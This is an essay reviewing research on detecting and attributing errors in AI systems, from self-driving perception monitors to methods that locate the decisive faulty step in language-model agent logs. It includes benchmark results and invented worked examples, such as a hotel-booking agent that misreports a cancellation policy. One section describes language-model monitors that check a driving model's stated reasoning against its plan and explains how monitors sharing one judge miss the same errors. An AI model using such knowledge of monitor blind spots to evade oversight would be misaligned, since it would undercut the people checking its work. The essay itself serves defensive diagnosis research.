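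Such mistakes can become permanent. Gao and Jiang prove that the labels stop changing once the model gives more than 50% probability to satisfying all the constraints, provided that any two permissible labellings differ in at least two places and the training steps are small enough. The program then keeps training on any labels it got wrong.

Stronger knowledge reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. In another experiment, only the true labels could satisfy every count, but the program still revised each pair of pictures separately. In one setting, 25 of 96 runs ended with every bird labelled a cat and every cat labelled a bird. Those labels violated some of the counts, so a consistency check would have exposed them, whereas the 93 runs in the first experiment would all have passed.

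### Does a rule that predicts errors explain them?

Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) write in *Metacognitive AI* that learning detection rules also produces an explanation of the errors. A rule explains why a program flagged a prediction, which is an advantage over a neural detector, but it is less clear that the rule explains why the prediction was wrong.

Shakarian and colleagues introduce a condition as something that "may cause the model to be incorrect". Their formal definition of an error-detecting condition is much weaker, requiring only that the model's precision be no higher when the condition holds than it is overall. A coin landing heads meets that definition, because the model is just as precise then as it is overall. A useful condition must be associated with lower precision, but that is still a correlation. In the metal study, the condition "another network predicts a spike"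 identifies the network that disagreed but not what the first network missed. A journey labelled "cycling" at 90 kilometres an hour is surely mislabelled, but the speed doesn't show whether frequent stops, faulty GPS readings or bad training examples caused the error.

The difference matters most under distribution shift. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition distribution invariant if it remains error-detecting across a given set of distributions. They expect contradictory labels to qualify, and at least one label in a contradictory pair must be wrong wherever the picture comes from. A speed limit learned in one city may not work in another, where trains may be faster. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and Bastian, 2025) provides simulated aerial images in different weather for testing whether detection rules still work after such shifts.

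Yang, Cornelio and colleagues (2025), in *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models*, use conditions that help detect errors but probably don't cause them. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from 2024, to turn algebra problems into equations. Typical conditions were that the number of equations fell within a certain range, or that ten answers to the same problem varied widely. Phi-3 Mini alone got 75.2% of the problems right. A detector based on these conditions flagged 36% of cases, and sending those to a larger model, GPT-4o, raised accuracy to 85.7%. A rival method that sent every case reached 91.4%, so the detector achieved about two-thirds of the gain with about a third of the calls to GPT-4o.

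The rules were evidently good at finding hard problems, and Yang and colleagues say that complex equations tend to go with harder questions. But when an answer has too many equations, the program can prompt the larger model to use fewer. This helps if the small model added an unnecessary equation, but it targets the wrong fault if the problem needs all of them and one contains a wrong sign. Still, feedback tailored to the triggered rules worked better than fixed feedback in their tests, so it gave the larger model something useful. To find out whether the number of equations causes errors, researchers could write versions of the same problem that need more or fewer equations, keep them equally difficult in other ways, and compare the error rates.

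## When models or modules disagree, which one is at fault?

Some error detection rules already treat a label as suspect when another network's output conflicts with it. Disagreement is useful evidence of an error because people can detect it without knowing the right answer in advance. If a car's radar reports an obstacle on the road ahead and its camera reports none, at least one of them is wrong, but someone still has to work out which.

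### Comparing a car's modules

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor for the part of a self-driving car that turns sensor data into a list of obstacles. They treat each module as a black box and compare the lists that different modules produce. Each comparison covers only the area that both sensors can see, and consists of three tests:

- the misdetection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles;
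- the misposition test pairs up the nearest obstacles and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart;
- the misclassification test fails if the two obstacles in any pair have different classes.

These tests are crude. Suppose the camera software misses a pedestrian and reports a nonexistent one ten metres away. The number of pedestrians still matches, so the misdetection test passes. The misposition test would probably fail, which would show that something is wrong but suggest the wrong kind of error.

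A diagnostic graph has a node for each thing that can go wrong, such as "the camera's list has a missing or extra obstacle", and links each problem to the tests it could affect. It also includes background knowledge, for example that a module is faulty if its output is wrong. The monitor runs all the tests and works back from the pattern of passes and failures, called the syndrome, to the problems that could have caused it.

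In a small example, one test compares the camera with the LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. Another compares the camera with the fusion module, which merges the sensors' lists into one. Both tests fail, so in Reiter's terms, {camera, LiDAR} and {camera, fusion} are conflicts. A wrong output from the camera alone could explain both failures. The other four possible explanations involve more than one wrong output: LiDAR and fusion, camera and LiDAR, camera and fusion, or all three.

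Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among such combinations. The simplest looks for the smallest set of problems that accounts for every failed test. It ignores the tests that passed, because two modules can agree by making the same mistake.

Another method, the factor graph, uses probabilities learned from past examples. For each problem i that a test covers, let dᵢ be the probability that the test detects it, aᵢ the probability of a false alarm, and fᵢ either 1 or 0 depending on whether the problem is present. One model of a test is

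P(test passes) = ∏ᵢ (1 − dᵢ)^fᵢ × (1 − aᵢ)^(1 − fᵢ)

Suppose d is 0.9 and a is 0.02 for both the camera and the LiDAR. If only the camera is wrong, the test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%. If both are wrong, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The lower probability makes sense when the two errors are unrelated, because there are two chances to detect an error. But if both modules miss the same animal, their lists match and the test is certain to pass.

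The third method trains a graph neural network to predict the problems directly from the test results.

### How many faulty units can the tests identify?

The earlier paper *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) borrowed a question from 1960s research on multiprocessor computers. If the units of a system test each other, how many can be faulty before the results no longer identify them? The theory assumes that a working unit always tests correctly, while a faulty one may return any result. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify all the faulty units when there are at most t of them.

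Take three classifiers, A, B and C, that look at the same deer. Each pair passes a test if its labels match. Here are two situations:

| Labels | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog; B: deer; C: deer | fail | fail | pass |
| A: deer; B: dog; C: dog | fail | fail | pass |

In the first row, A is wrong. In the second, B and C are wrong in the same way. Both rows give the same test results, so we can identify the faulty unit from them only if we already know that at most one unit is faulty. The system is 1-diagnosable but not 2-diagnosable.

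In general, n units can be t-diagnosable only if n ≥ 2t + 1, so the faulty units must be a minority. A fourth classifier wouldn't help, because the four could split two against two. With five, any two faulty classifiers are outnumbered.

Identifying faulty units depends on which units test which, as well as on how many units there are. Suppose five units form a ring in which 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, 3 tests 4, 4 tests 5 and 5 tests 1. Only the test of unit 1 fails. If at most one unit is faulty, it must be unit 1. If two may be faulty, unit 2 could be faulty as well, because only unit 1 tests it and we can't trust unit 1's results. Identifying t faults requires that each unit be tested by at least t others, and that groups of units test enough units outside the group.

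Antonante and colleagues applied these conditions to an example with 11 modules that work out a car's position from GPS, a map, LiDAR, cameras and motion sensors. A system of 11 modules could in principle be 5-diagnosable, but with the tests in the example, this one was only 1-diagnosable.

Comparing outputs over time adds more tests. For the three fastest modules in the example, combining three snapshots over 0.02 seconds raised diagnosability from 1 to 3. However, this analysis counts each module separately in each snapshot, so one module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults, the most that can be diagnosed. The improvement therefore helps mostly with brief faults.

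The 2022 paper shows how much these guarantees depend on the tests. For the system in its experiments, the guaranteed number of identifiable problems was:

| Assumption about a test when something it covers is wrong | Problems guaranteed identifiable |
|---|---|
| It always fails | 5 |
| It fails, unless everything it covers is wrong, when it may pass | 3 |
| It may pass or fail | 0 |

In the experiments, the method that looks for the smallest set of problems made the last assumption, so it ran without any guarantee. It may still have performed well, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

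### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, the driving software that Baidu publishes, in a simulator that supplies the true position and class of every obstacle. They monitored four modules, for the camera, LiDAR, radar and fusion. Each module could have one kind of fault and its output could have three kinds of error, so there were 16 possible problems and 18 tests to find them.

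The ten driving scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road. The monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds. Of 1,650 snapshots, 165 were for testing. The researchers also included two simple rules for comparison. One blames everything that a failed test covers. The other blames whichever module comes lower in a fixed order of reliability: radar, fusion, LiDAR, camera. All figures in the table are accuracies:

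| Method | Identifying problems, overall | In outputs | In modules | Detecting that anything is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Order of reliability | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of problems | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

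The factor graph was best overall, but it beat the fixed order of reliability by about 24 of 2,640 judgments, and the fixed order was better at identifying the faulty module. The fixed order probably worked because the designer's ranking suited these scenarios. When the camera and radar disagreed, it would always treat the camera as faulty, even if the radar were wrong.

The factor graph was worse than the simple rules at detecting that something was wrong, because it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. Its precision in identifying problems was 85% and its recall 67%, so it missed about a third of them. Its accuracy was high partly because many of the 16 possible problems were absent at any given moment.

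The snapshots are also only 0.3 seconds apart. If neighbouring ones from the same drive fell into both the training and test data, the test was easier than one on a new road would be. A better check is a scenario not used in training, in which a deer crosses the road and the camera software fails to detect it. The radar does detect it, so the test that compares the two sensors fails, and the factor graph correctly identifies the camera as the source of the fault. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the warning time averaged 7.54 seconds, and there were no false alarms.

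The alarm stopped for a few metres as the car approached, even though the deer was still there. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but the LiDAR software missed it too. Both lists now lacked the deer, so no test failed.

A correct answer in these experiments shows where the error is but not what caused it. The only fault listed for the camera and LiDAR networks is "out-of-distribution sample", an input unlike the training data. The researchers counted this fault as present whenever the network's output contained an error. A network that missed the deer because of wrong labels in its training data would therefore get the same diagnosis as one whose training data contained no deer.

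### Subsystems that explain themselves

Two lists of obstacles are easy to compare because they have the same form, but most parts of a car produce outputs that can't be compared directly, such as labels from the vision system, point clouds from the LiDAR and numerical logs from the brakes. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Gilpin (2020) translates all of these outputs into short symbolic statements, such as "the object is moving". A program called a reasonableness monitor checks each subsystem's statements against common-sense rules and gives reasons for its verdict. Another program, the explanation synthesizer, compares the reasons and deals with conflicts.

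In one version, the monitor checks a description of a scene in these steps:

1. It picks out the actor, the verb and the object.
2. It links the verb to one of a few basic physical actions, using ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.
3. It checks whether the actor and object are suitable for that action.

The monitor rejects "a mailbox crosses the street" because crossing is a kind of moving and a mailbox can't move itself. If the description adds "in a hurricane", the monitor treats the action as a push by an outside force and accepts it. Another version of the monitor uses driving rules. A script extracted 221 from the Massachusetts driver's handbook, and Gilpin kept 90. Under these rules, for example, moving forward is unreasonable when a pedestrian is in the road.

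Gilpin wrote 100 scene descriptions, half of them unreasonable, to test the first version. The test of the driving rules used 24 situations, which combined four traffic light states, three manoeuvres, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 correctly, which is unsurprising with so few rules and combinations. One hundred people recruited online rated how convincing 40 of the explanations were, giving an average of 3.94 out of 5. These ratings measure only plausibility, so they are weak evidence that the monitor identifies the right cause.

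The thesis applies the full system to the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. According to Gilpin, the vision system labelled the pedestrian as a bicycle, a vehicle and an unknown object. The monitor flags three different objects in one place as unreasonable, so the system gives the labels less weight. But it keeps the fact that something was there, which the synthesizer can use as evidence.

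The synthesizer settles conflicts by following a list of priorities that starts with the passengers' safety. The passengers count as safe if the car isn't changing speed or direction suddenly and there is no threat. Gilpin defines a threat as a large, moving object nearby. Read literally, this definition leaves out large objects that aren't moving, such as the overturned truck in Antonante and colleagues' simulations.

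Using priorities in this way also mixes the question of what the car should do with the question of which module is wrong. If the LiDAR reports a large moving object and the camera doesn't, braking is sensible even if the LiDAR is probably wrong, because ignoring a real object would be much worse than braking unnecessarily. A system can therefore choose the right action while relying on the module that made the error. Someone who later wants to repair the car needs to know which module that was.

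Gilpin and colleagues recreated the Uber crash in a simulator and checked that the system detected the inconsistency and gave an explanation resembling the official account. This shows that the design can handle a crash it was built to explain. Gilpin also inserted errors into recorded driving data and reports that the synthesizer made failure detection more robust. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of the field, points out that there was no user study of the system-wide explanations, so nobody has measured how useful they are in practice.

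Recent driving models can explain themselves in English. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a language model can tell when a driving model's stated reasoning doesn't match the path it plans. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, F1 was 0.61 when the judge received the path as raw coordinates and 0.82, the best result, when it received a description of the path relative to the lanes. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller judge, reached 0.71 with the lane information, so the form of the evidence mattered more here than the size of the judge. Much of the improvement came from judges no longer mistaking bends in the road for lane changes.

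### Which models should we believe?

The same problem arises when several models do the same job. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* considers a team that has to use existing models in an unfamiliar place, such as a disaster area, where nobody has labelled any pictures. The program first applies error detection rules that it learned separately for each model from the training data. It then decides which of the remaining predictions to believe:

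assign(c, ω) ← ¬error(i, c, ω) ∧ (fᵢ(ω) = c) ∧ accept(i, c)

Object ω gets the label c if model i predicts c for it, no error rule flags that prediction, and the program accepts model i's predictions of class c. The program chooses which classes to accept from each model, so it can accept a model's "vehicle" labels while rejecting all its "pedestrian" labels. It looks for the choices that assign the most labels while keeping the rate of contradictions, such as one object with two classes, below a limit δ.

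Here is an invented example with 100 objects and two models, one trained on foggy pictures and the other on rainy ones:

| Number of objects | Fog model | Rain model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | vehicle | vehicle |
| 20 | vehicle | pedestrian |
| 20 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| 10 | nothing detected | pedestrian |

Accepting every label gives 120 labels, because 20 objects get two each. Those 20 contradictions are about 17% of the labels. If the limit is 10%, the program has to reject some labels. Rejecting the rain model's "pedestrian" labels would leave 90 labels and no contradictions. Rejecting the fog model's "vehicle" labels would leave 100, because the rain model also found the 50 undisputed vehicles. The program therefore rejects the fog model's "vehicle" labels and labels the 20 disputed objects as pedestrians.

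This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on how many labels remain, not on which model is right. If the disputed objects are vehicles, the program has chosen the wrong label for all 20. With a limit of 20%, it would accept everything, and a tie-breaker would give each disputed object the more confident model's label.

As in Reiter's theory, the program starts by assuming that everything is correct and drops as few of these assumptions as possible. Its diagnosis is coarser, though, because it attributes faults to a model's use of a whole class.

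The experiments used simulated aerial pictures of a city containing pedestrians, vehicles, construction and nature. Each of the six detectors was trained on one condition: rain, snow, fog, falling maple leaves, dust or clear weather. The 15 test sets mixed these conditions at different strengths. An exact search for the best choices beat the best single model on all 15, with average relative gains of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. The tie-breaker made no difference to these results, so the gains didn't come from just picking the more confident model.

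The average F1 rose from about 0.42 to 0.47. The researchers tried eleven limits, from 1% to 100%. On the test set they show in detail, limits between 10% and 30% worked best. A team in a new place would have no labelled pictures to compare limits with.

### A stronger vote

The paper also compared abduction with a majority vote among the six detectors. The vote's average F1 was 0.20, compared with 0.35 for an average single detector, so the vote was a weak baseline.

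In August 2026, Leiva and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer detectors and several kinds of vote. The strongest, plurality voting, considers only the models that detected an object and picks their most common label. These are the average F1 scores over the 15 test sets:

| Method | First paper | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Vote (the strongest in August 2026) | 0.20 | 0.64 |
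| Abduction with exact search | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Abduction improved on the best single model by about the same proportion as before, but a simple vote now did just as well. The counting method made a large difference. When a model that detected nothing counted as voting for "no object", the vote's F1 fell to 0.46, below the best single model. The detectors had changed too, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.20 to 0.64 came from a better vote.

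Both papers use information that a team in a new place wouldn't have. To compare the models' labels, a program must first decide which detections refer to the same object. The researchers did this by matching detections to the true objects in each picture. In the August paper, they then removed every detection that matched no real object, so the methods never had to decide whether an object was there. Voting and abduction both had this advantage, so the comparison between them may still be fair, but both probably scored higher than they would in use.

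Abduction did have an advantage over voting when the researchers deliberately made several models give the same wrong label.

### Hand-written and learned conditions

The August paper also changed where the error detection rules get their conditions. Earlier conditions used knowledge of the scene, such as whether a detected pedestrian is on a street or whether an object's size is unusual for its class. The street condition needs a map of the streets in the picture, which may not exist for a new place.

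Leiva and colleagues replaced these conditions with one learned from each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each detection. For every model, the program groups the training embeddings of each class into three clusters and records the cluster centres, 12 in total for four classes. A classifier then uses a new detection's distances to these centres to estimate how likely the detection is to be an error. The condition holds if this estimate exceeds a threshold.

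Replacing hand-written conditions with learned ones changed the final F1 by less than 0.002 on the test sets compared. This suggests that a team could do without the hand-written knowledge, at least for this task. But the two kinds of rule flagged very different detections. In one setting, 3,347 detections were flagged only by the learned rules, 4,921 only by the hand-written ones, and 405 by both, which is 4.7% of all the detections flagged.

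Combining the two kinds of rule didn't help, even though they find different errors. On one of the hardest test sets, F1 was 0.342 with the learned rules alone and 0.344 with the hand-written ones alone. It fell to 0.330 when a flag from either was enough, and to 0.329 when both had to agree. Leiva and colleagues attribute the loss to the combined filter discarding correct predictions.

Another possible reason that such different rules lead to the same score is that the score hardly depends on them. On average, the learned conditions found only 19% of the errors, with a precision of 74%, and the choice among models may mostly determine the score. Running the same program with no error rules would test this. If F1 stayed near 0.63, the match between learned and hand-written knowledge would be weak evidence of the quality of either.

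The two kinds of condition also differ in how much an analyst can learn from them. An analyst can check "This pedestrian isn't on a street" in the picture. A high error estimate based on 12 distances might be just as accurate, but it doesn't show the analyst what to look for.

### Errors that all the models share

Another experiment in the August paper used real aerial pictures, taken in both colour and infrared. One detector trained on the colour pictures and another on infrared pictures of the same scenes. The test set contained 250 colour and 250 infrared pictures from different places, so each detector had to handle a kind of picture it hadn't trained on. The scores for this test did count detections that matched no real object.

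The two detectors almost never contradicted each other (the contradiction rate was 0.0002), so abduction had almost nothing to resolve. It therefore gave the same F1 as plurality voting, 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector's own 0.680.

Even combined, the two detectors still had a recall of only 58%, so about 42% of the real objects didn't get a correct label. Most of these errors produced no contradiction, because this method counts one only when an object has two different labels. If both detectors miss a truck, it has no label, and if only one finds it, it has just one. A test that compares the number of objects, like Antonante and colleagues' misdetection test, would detect the second case but not the first.

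Training on the same scenes may also have given the detectors similar weaknesses. For example, vans were rare in the training pictures and look much like trucks from above, and neither detector learned to recognise them. Leiva and colleagues also point out that methods that choose among existing predictions cannot recover an object's correct label if no model predicted it.

Adding another monitor doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In one case from *Drive the Thoughts*, a driving model's stated plan was to keep its distance from a slow vehicle ahead, and people judged the planned path consistent with that plan. Two monitors, one with lane information and one without, used the same language model as their judge. Both judged the path inconsistent because they interpreted a slight acceleration as closing the gap.

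A source that fails for different reasons is more useful. The radar exposed the camera's error with the deer because radar doesn't depend on recognising a deer in a picture. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could have kept the alarm on after the deer left the radar's view, by using the knowledge that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish. This would have helped even while the camera and LiDAR agreed.

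Errors that all the models share don't show up as disagreements, so an analyst has to check cases where the models agree to find out how common these errors are. Suppose the analyst checks 200 randomly chosen objects that all the models labeled the same way and finds that 10 of the labels are wrong. Shared errors then affect roughly 5% of the agreed labels.

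## Can explicit rules find the step where a language-model agent went wrong?

A car's sensors record the same road at the same time, so a monitor can compare their outputs. In a language-model agent, each step builds on earlier ones. If one step gets a fact wrong, later steps tend to repeat the error, so the rest of the agent's work can look consistent.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six.

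Researchers call the recorded sequence of an agent's steps, tool calls and results a trajectory. In a sample of failures from Magentic-One, a team of agents that handles web and file tasks, the median trajectory had 33 steps and the longest had 130. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program raises an error where it fails, whereas an agent can fail silently and show the effects of a bad decision many steps later. Agents also behave partly at random, so a developer who reruns the task may not see the same failure.

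### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined a task called failure attribution, which is to name the agent responsible for a failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ ends in failure and 0 if it succeeds, and let τₜ be the same trajectory with the action at step t corrected. The mistake at step t is decisive if

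Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In the film example, correcting the comparison at step 16 would have led to the right answer, and the table from step 12 was fine.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on what happens after it is corrected. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, all later actions are also made correct. Taken literally, this would make an agent's first mistake decisive in nearly every trajectory, even a typing error that it fixed a moment later, because a run with no mistakes left will normally succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the run continue from the corrected step. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the result then depends partly on chance. If 16 of 20 reruns succeed after a correction,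 but 12 of 20 succeed when the agent repeats the original mistake, the correction raised the success rate only from 60% to 80%, and a single successful rerun would be weak evidence that the mistake was decisive.

### Language models as judges

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed trajectories from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from automatically generated teams and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One. Three experts read the logs and judged which steps were decisive, without rerunning anything.

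Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same steps using one of three methods. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. GPT-4o named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log (53.5%) and the step most accurately when it went step by step (14.2%). Both figures are averages over the two parts of the benchmark and over runs in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task. Choosing a step at random would have scored 11.6%. On the longest logs, all three methods scored close to zero.

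Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Terra named the right step in 52% of the short trajectories, and Claude Opus 4.8 named it in 39% of the Magentic-One trajectories. The percentages imply samples of only 63 and 28 trajectories, so one trajectory changes the second figure by 3.6 points.

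In some of the remaining errors, the model may have found the right step but reported the wrong one. When Deng and colleagues gave whole logs to the model GLM-5.2, it named the exact step 17.9% of the time and was within one step 46.7% of the time. This gap suggests that it often found the right place but gave a neighbouring number. Zheng and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the numbers that small models compute internally for each step. On the short trajectories, the classifier for Qwen 2.5 7B found 47.6% of the decisive steps, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. But the classifiers learned from labelled trajectories in the same benchmark, so they may partly have learned which kinds of step the annotators tend to blame.

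### Checking a trajectory against constraints

AgentRx gives the judge more to work with than the raw log. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, look for the critical step, which they define as the first failure from which the agent doesn't recover. Their program works as follows:

1. It converts the log into a common format, since every agent system records its steps differently.
2. A language model writes constraints. Some come from the tool schemas, which specify the inputs and outputs of each tool, and from written policies if there are any. Others come from the task and the steps so far.
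3. The program tests each constraint wherever it applies. A constraint has a guard, such as "the agent is deleting data", and an assertion that must hold in that case, such as "the user has confirmed". Ordinary code checks exact conditions, and a language model checks the vaguer ones.
4. The program records each violation with its step number and the evidence.
5. A language model reads the trajectory and the violations, with or without a checklist of failure categories, and names the critical step and its category. It can overrule a violation that seems irrelevant.

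In one trajectory, a shopping agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and found that the agent's number was wrong.

Microsoft announced AgentRx in March 2026, in *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, together with 115 failed trajectories that people had labelled by hand. They came from Magentic-One, from a simulated shop called τ-bench, and from Flash, which investigates faults in cloud services. The labels use nine categories:

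- plan adherence failure: the agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones;
- invention of new information: it states or alters facts without any basis;
- invalid invocation: it calls a tool with missing or malformed inputs;
- misinterpretation of tool output: it misreads what a tool returned;
- intent–plan misalignment: it misunderstands the user's goal and plans for the wrong one;
- under-specified user intent: it lacks information that it needs from the user;
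- intent not supported: no available tool can do what the user asks;
- guardrails triggered: a safety rule or access restriction blocks it;
- system failure: a tool or connection breaks down.

Microsoft reported gains over prompting alone of 23.6 percentage points in locating the critical step and 22.9 in naming the cause. It gave no absolute scores, but a later version of the paper does, for an enlarged set of 170 trajectories. That version also tests the list of violations separately. The figures below show how often GPT-5, as the judge, named the exact step:

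| Source | Trajectories | Judge alone | With violations | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 39.3% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Other datasets | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 55.6% | 61.5% |

The violations raised accuracy, weighted by the number of trajectories, from about 49% to 55%. This is a better measure of what the constraints contribute than the 23.6 points, because the judge and the trajectories stay the same. The gain was 12.8 points on τ-bench but only 1.5 on Flash and Magentic-One. This may be because τ-bench comes with a written policy, while the constraints for the other two had to come from tool schemas and the trajectories themselves.

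When Barke and colleagues compare AgentRx with Zhang and colleagues' method, they use AgentRx's best configuration for each source. For Flash, that configuration uses the checklist without any violations, so its score of 82.5% isn't evidence that the constraints help. The best configurations for naming the category had accuracies ranging from 46% on Magentic-One to 66% on Flash, compared with 36% and 59% for the judge alone.

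The violations helped with some categories of failure much more than others. On τ-bench, adding them to the checklist raised accuracy on intent–plan misalignment from 6% to 61%. Accuracy on under-specified user intent stayed at zero, although a third of the τ-bench failures were in that category. Constraints may be poorly suited to this kind of failure, because the agent may not have broken any rule when the user left something out.

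### When the first violation isn't the cause

In this invented trajectory, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest hotel in Lyon that offers free cancellation. The last column assumes that the agent continues by itself after the correction.

| Step | What the agent does | Constraint violated | Would correcting this step save the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "12 May" and gets an error message | Dates must have the form 2027-05-12 | No |
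| 2 | Repeats the search correctly and finds hotel A (€90, no refunds) and hotel B (€105, free cancellation) | None | There is nothing to correct |
| 3 | Writes "Hotel A is the cheapest match" | None | Yes |
| 4 | Books hotel A | A booking must meet the user's conditions | Yes |
| 5 | Tells the user that cancellation is free | Statements must match the tool's output | No |

The agent recovered from the first violation, at step 1, by itself. Correcting that step would only have saved a search, and the agent would probably still have misread the same results. Correcting either step 3 or step 4 would have saved the task, so step 3 is decisive because it came earlier, yet it violates no rule on the list. Like one of Reiter's conflicts, the violation at step 4 shows that something was wrong in the choice or the booking, but not which.

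A judge that always blamed the first violation would therefore choose step 1, and one that blamed the most harmful violation would probably choose step 4. To flag step 3, AgentRx would need to write a new constraint during the run, as it did for the T-shirts. For example, the constraint could require that any hotel the agent calls a match has free cancellation in the search results.

Barke and colleagues found similar problems in real trajectories. In one from Magentic-One, the orchestrator, which directs the other agents, based its plan on a PDF download that had not happened. AgentRx singled out a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, so it gave the cause as "guardrails triggered" instead of "invention of new information". In one from Flash, a database query failed because of a connection problem, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had chosen its queries, which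 pointed to the wrong category.

Language models without any constraints have a similar weakness. *Graph of States* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reasoning back to a cause often stop at a superficial symptom.

### Following an error from step to step

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 turn the trajectory into a graph that shows how one step affected another, which a list of violations leaves out.

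DeFA first links each tool request to its result and each instruction to the step that carried it out. A language model then adds links wherever a later step used something from an earlier one. The model uses these links to look for suspicious steps, trace where their information came from, and check whether later steps repeated, amplified or corrected the error. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps and estimates which correction would have made the task succeed. In the film example, the graph has the path 12 → 16 → 19, and comparing steps 12 and 16 shows that the agent misread a correct table.

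With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When trajectories. When Deng and colleagues gave the final judge the same suspects and evidence but removed the links that show how errors spread, accuracy fell to 40.2%. The links therefore help the judge choose among the suspects, as well as shortening the list.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, works backwards from the step where the failure becomes visible. It also looks for loops where agents repeat an unsuccessful action, because a stuck agent may not have passed on any false information. Without this search, its accuracy on the short trajectories dropped from 50.0% to 33.3%. EMFA also has fixed rules for assigning blame, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. Such rules could improve its score simply by matching the annotators' conventions.

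These are some of the best results on Who&When, with older ones for comparison. All figures are for naming the exact step, and I have pooled the two parts where the last column gives a figure for Zhang and colleagues or EMFA:

| Method | Language model | Short trajectories | Magentic-One | All 184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, without the correct answer (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
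| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | – |
| Direct prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | – |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| AgentRx, rerun by Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 38.6% |
| DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

Better language models account for much of the progress since 2025. GPT-5.6 Terra with a direct prompt does about as well as EMFA with GPT-4o. But the method still matters. With GLM-5.2, the best of Zhang and colleagues' prompts scored 31.5%, AgentRx 38.6% and DeFA 52.7%. Long trajectories remain difficult. DeFA found only 17.2% of the decisive steps in trajectories of 33 to 130 steps.

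Diagnosis can also improve without explicit structure. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a lightweight model that generates no text locates the faulty step better than language-model judges do, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. But the model only scores each step, so a developer still has to work out what went wrong at the step it identifies.

The links in these graphs are weaker evidence of causation than the name "causal graph" suggests, because a language model infers them from the log and nobody tests them by experiment. For example, the model infers that step 16 used the table from step 12, but nobody changes step 12 to see whether step 16 changes too. DeFA and EMFA both only estimate what a correction would have done.

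### Rerunning the suspects

Other methods run the agent again. Deng and colleagues mention REFLECT and CausalFlow, which correct or change a suspected step and observe the result, and FAMAS, which compares repeated runs of the same task. AgenTracer uses reruns and planted faults to produce training examples for a smaller model. AgenTracer's training set had about 2,500 labelled failures, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). In Liao and colleagues' comparison, AgenTracer found 37.3% of the decisive steps in the short trajectories and 20.7% in the Magentic-One ones.

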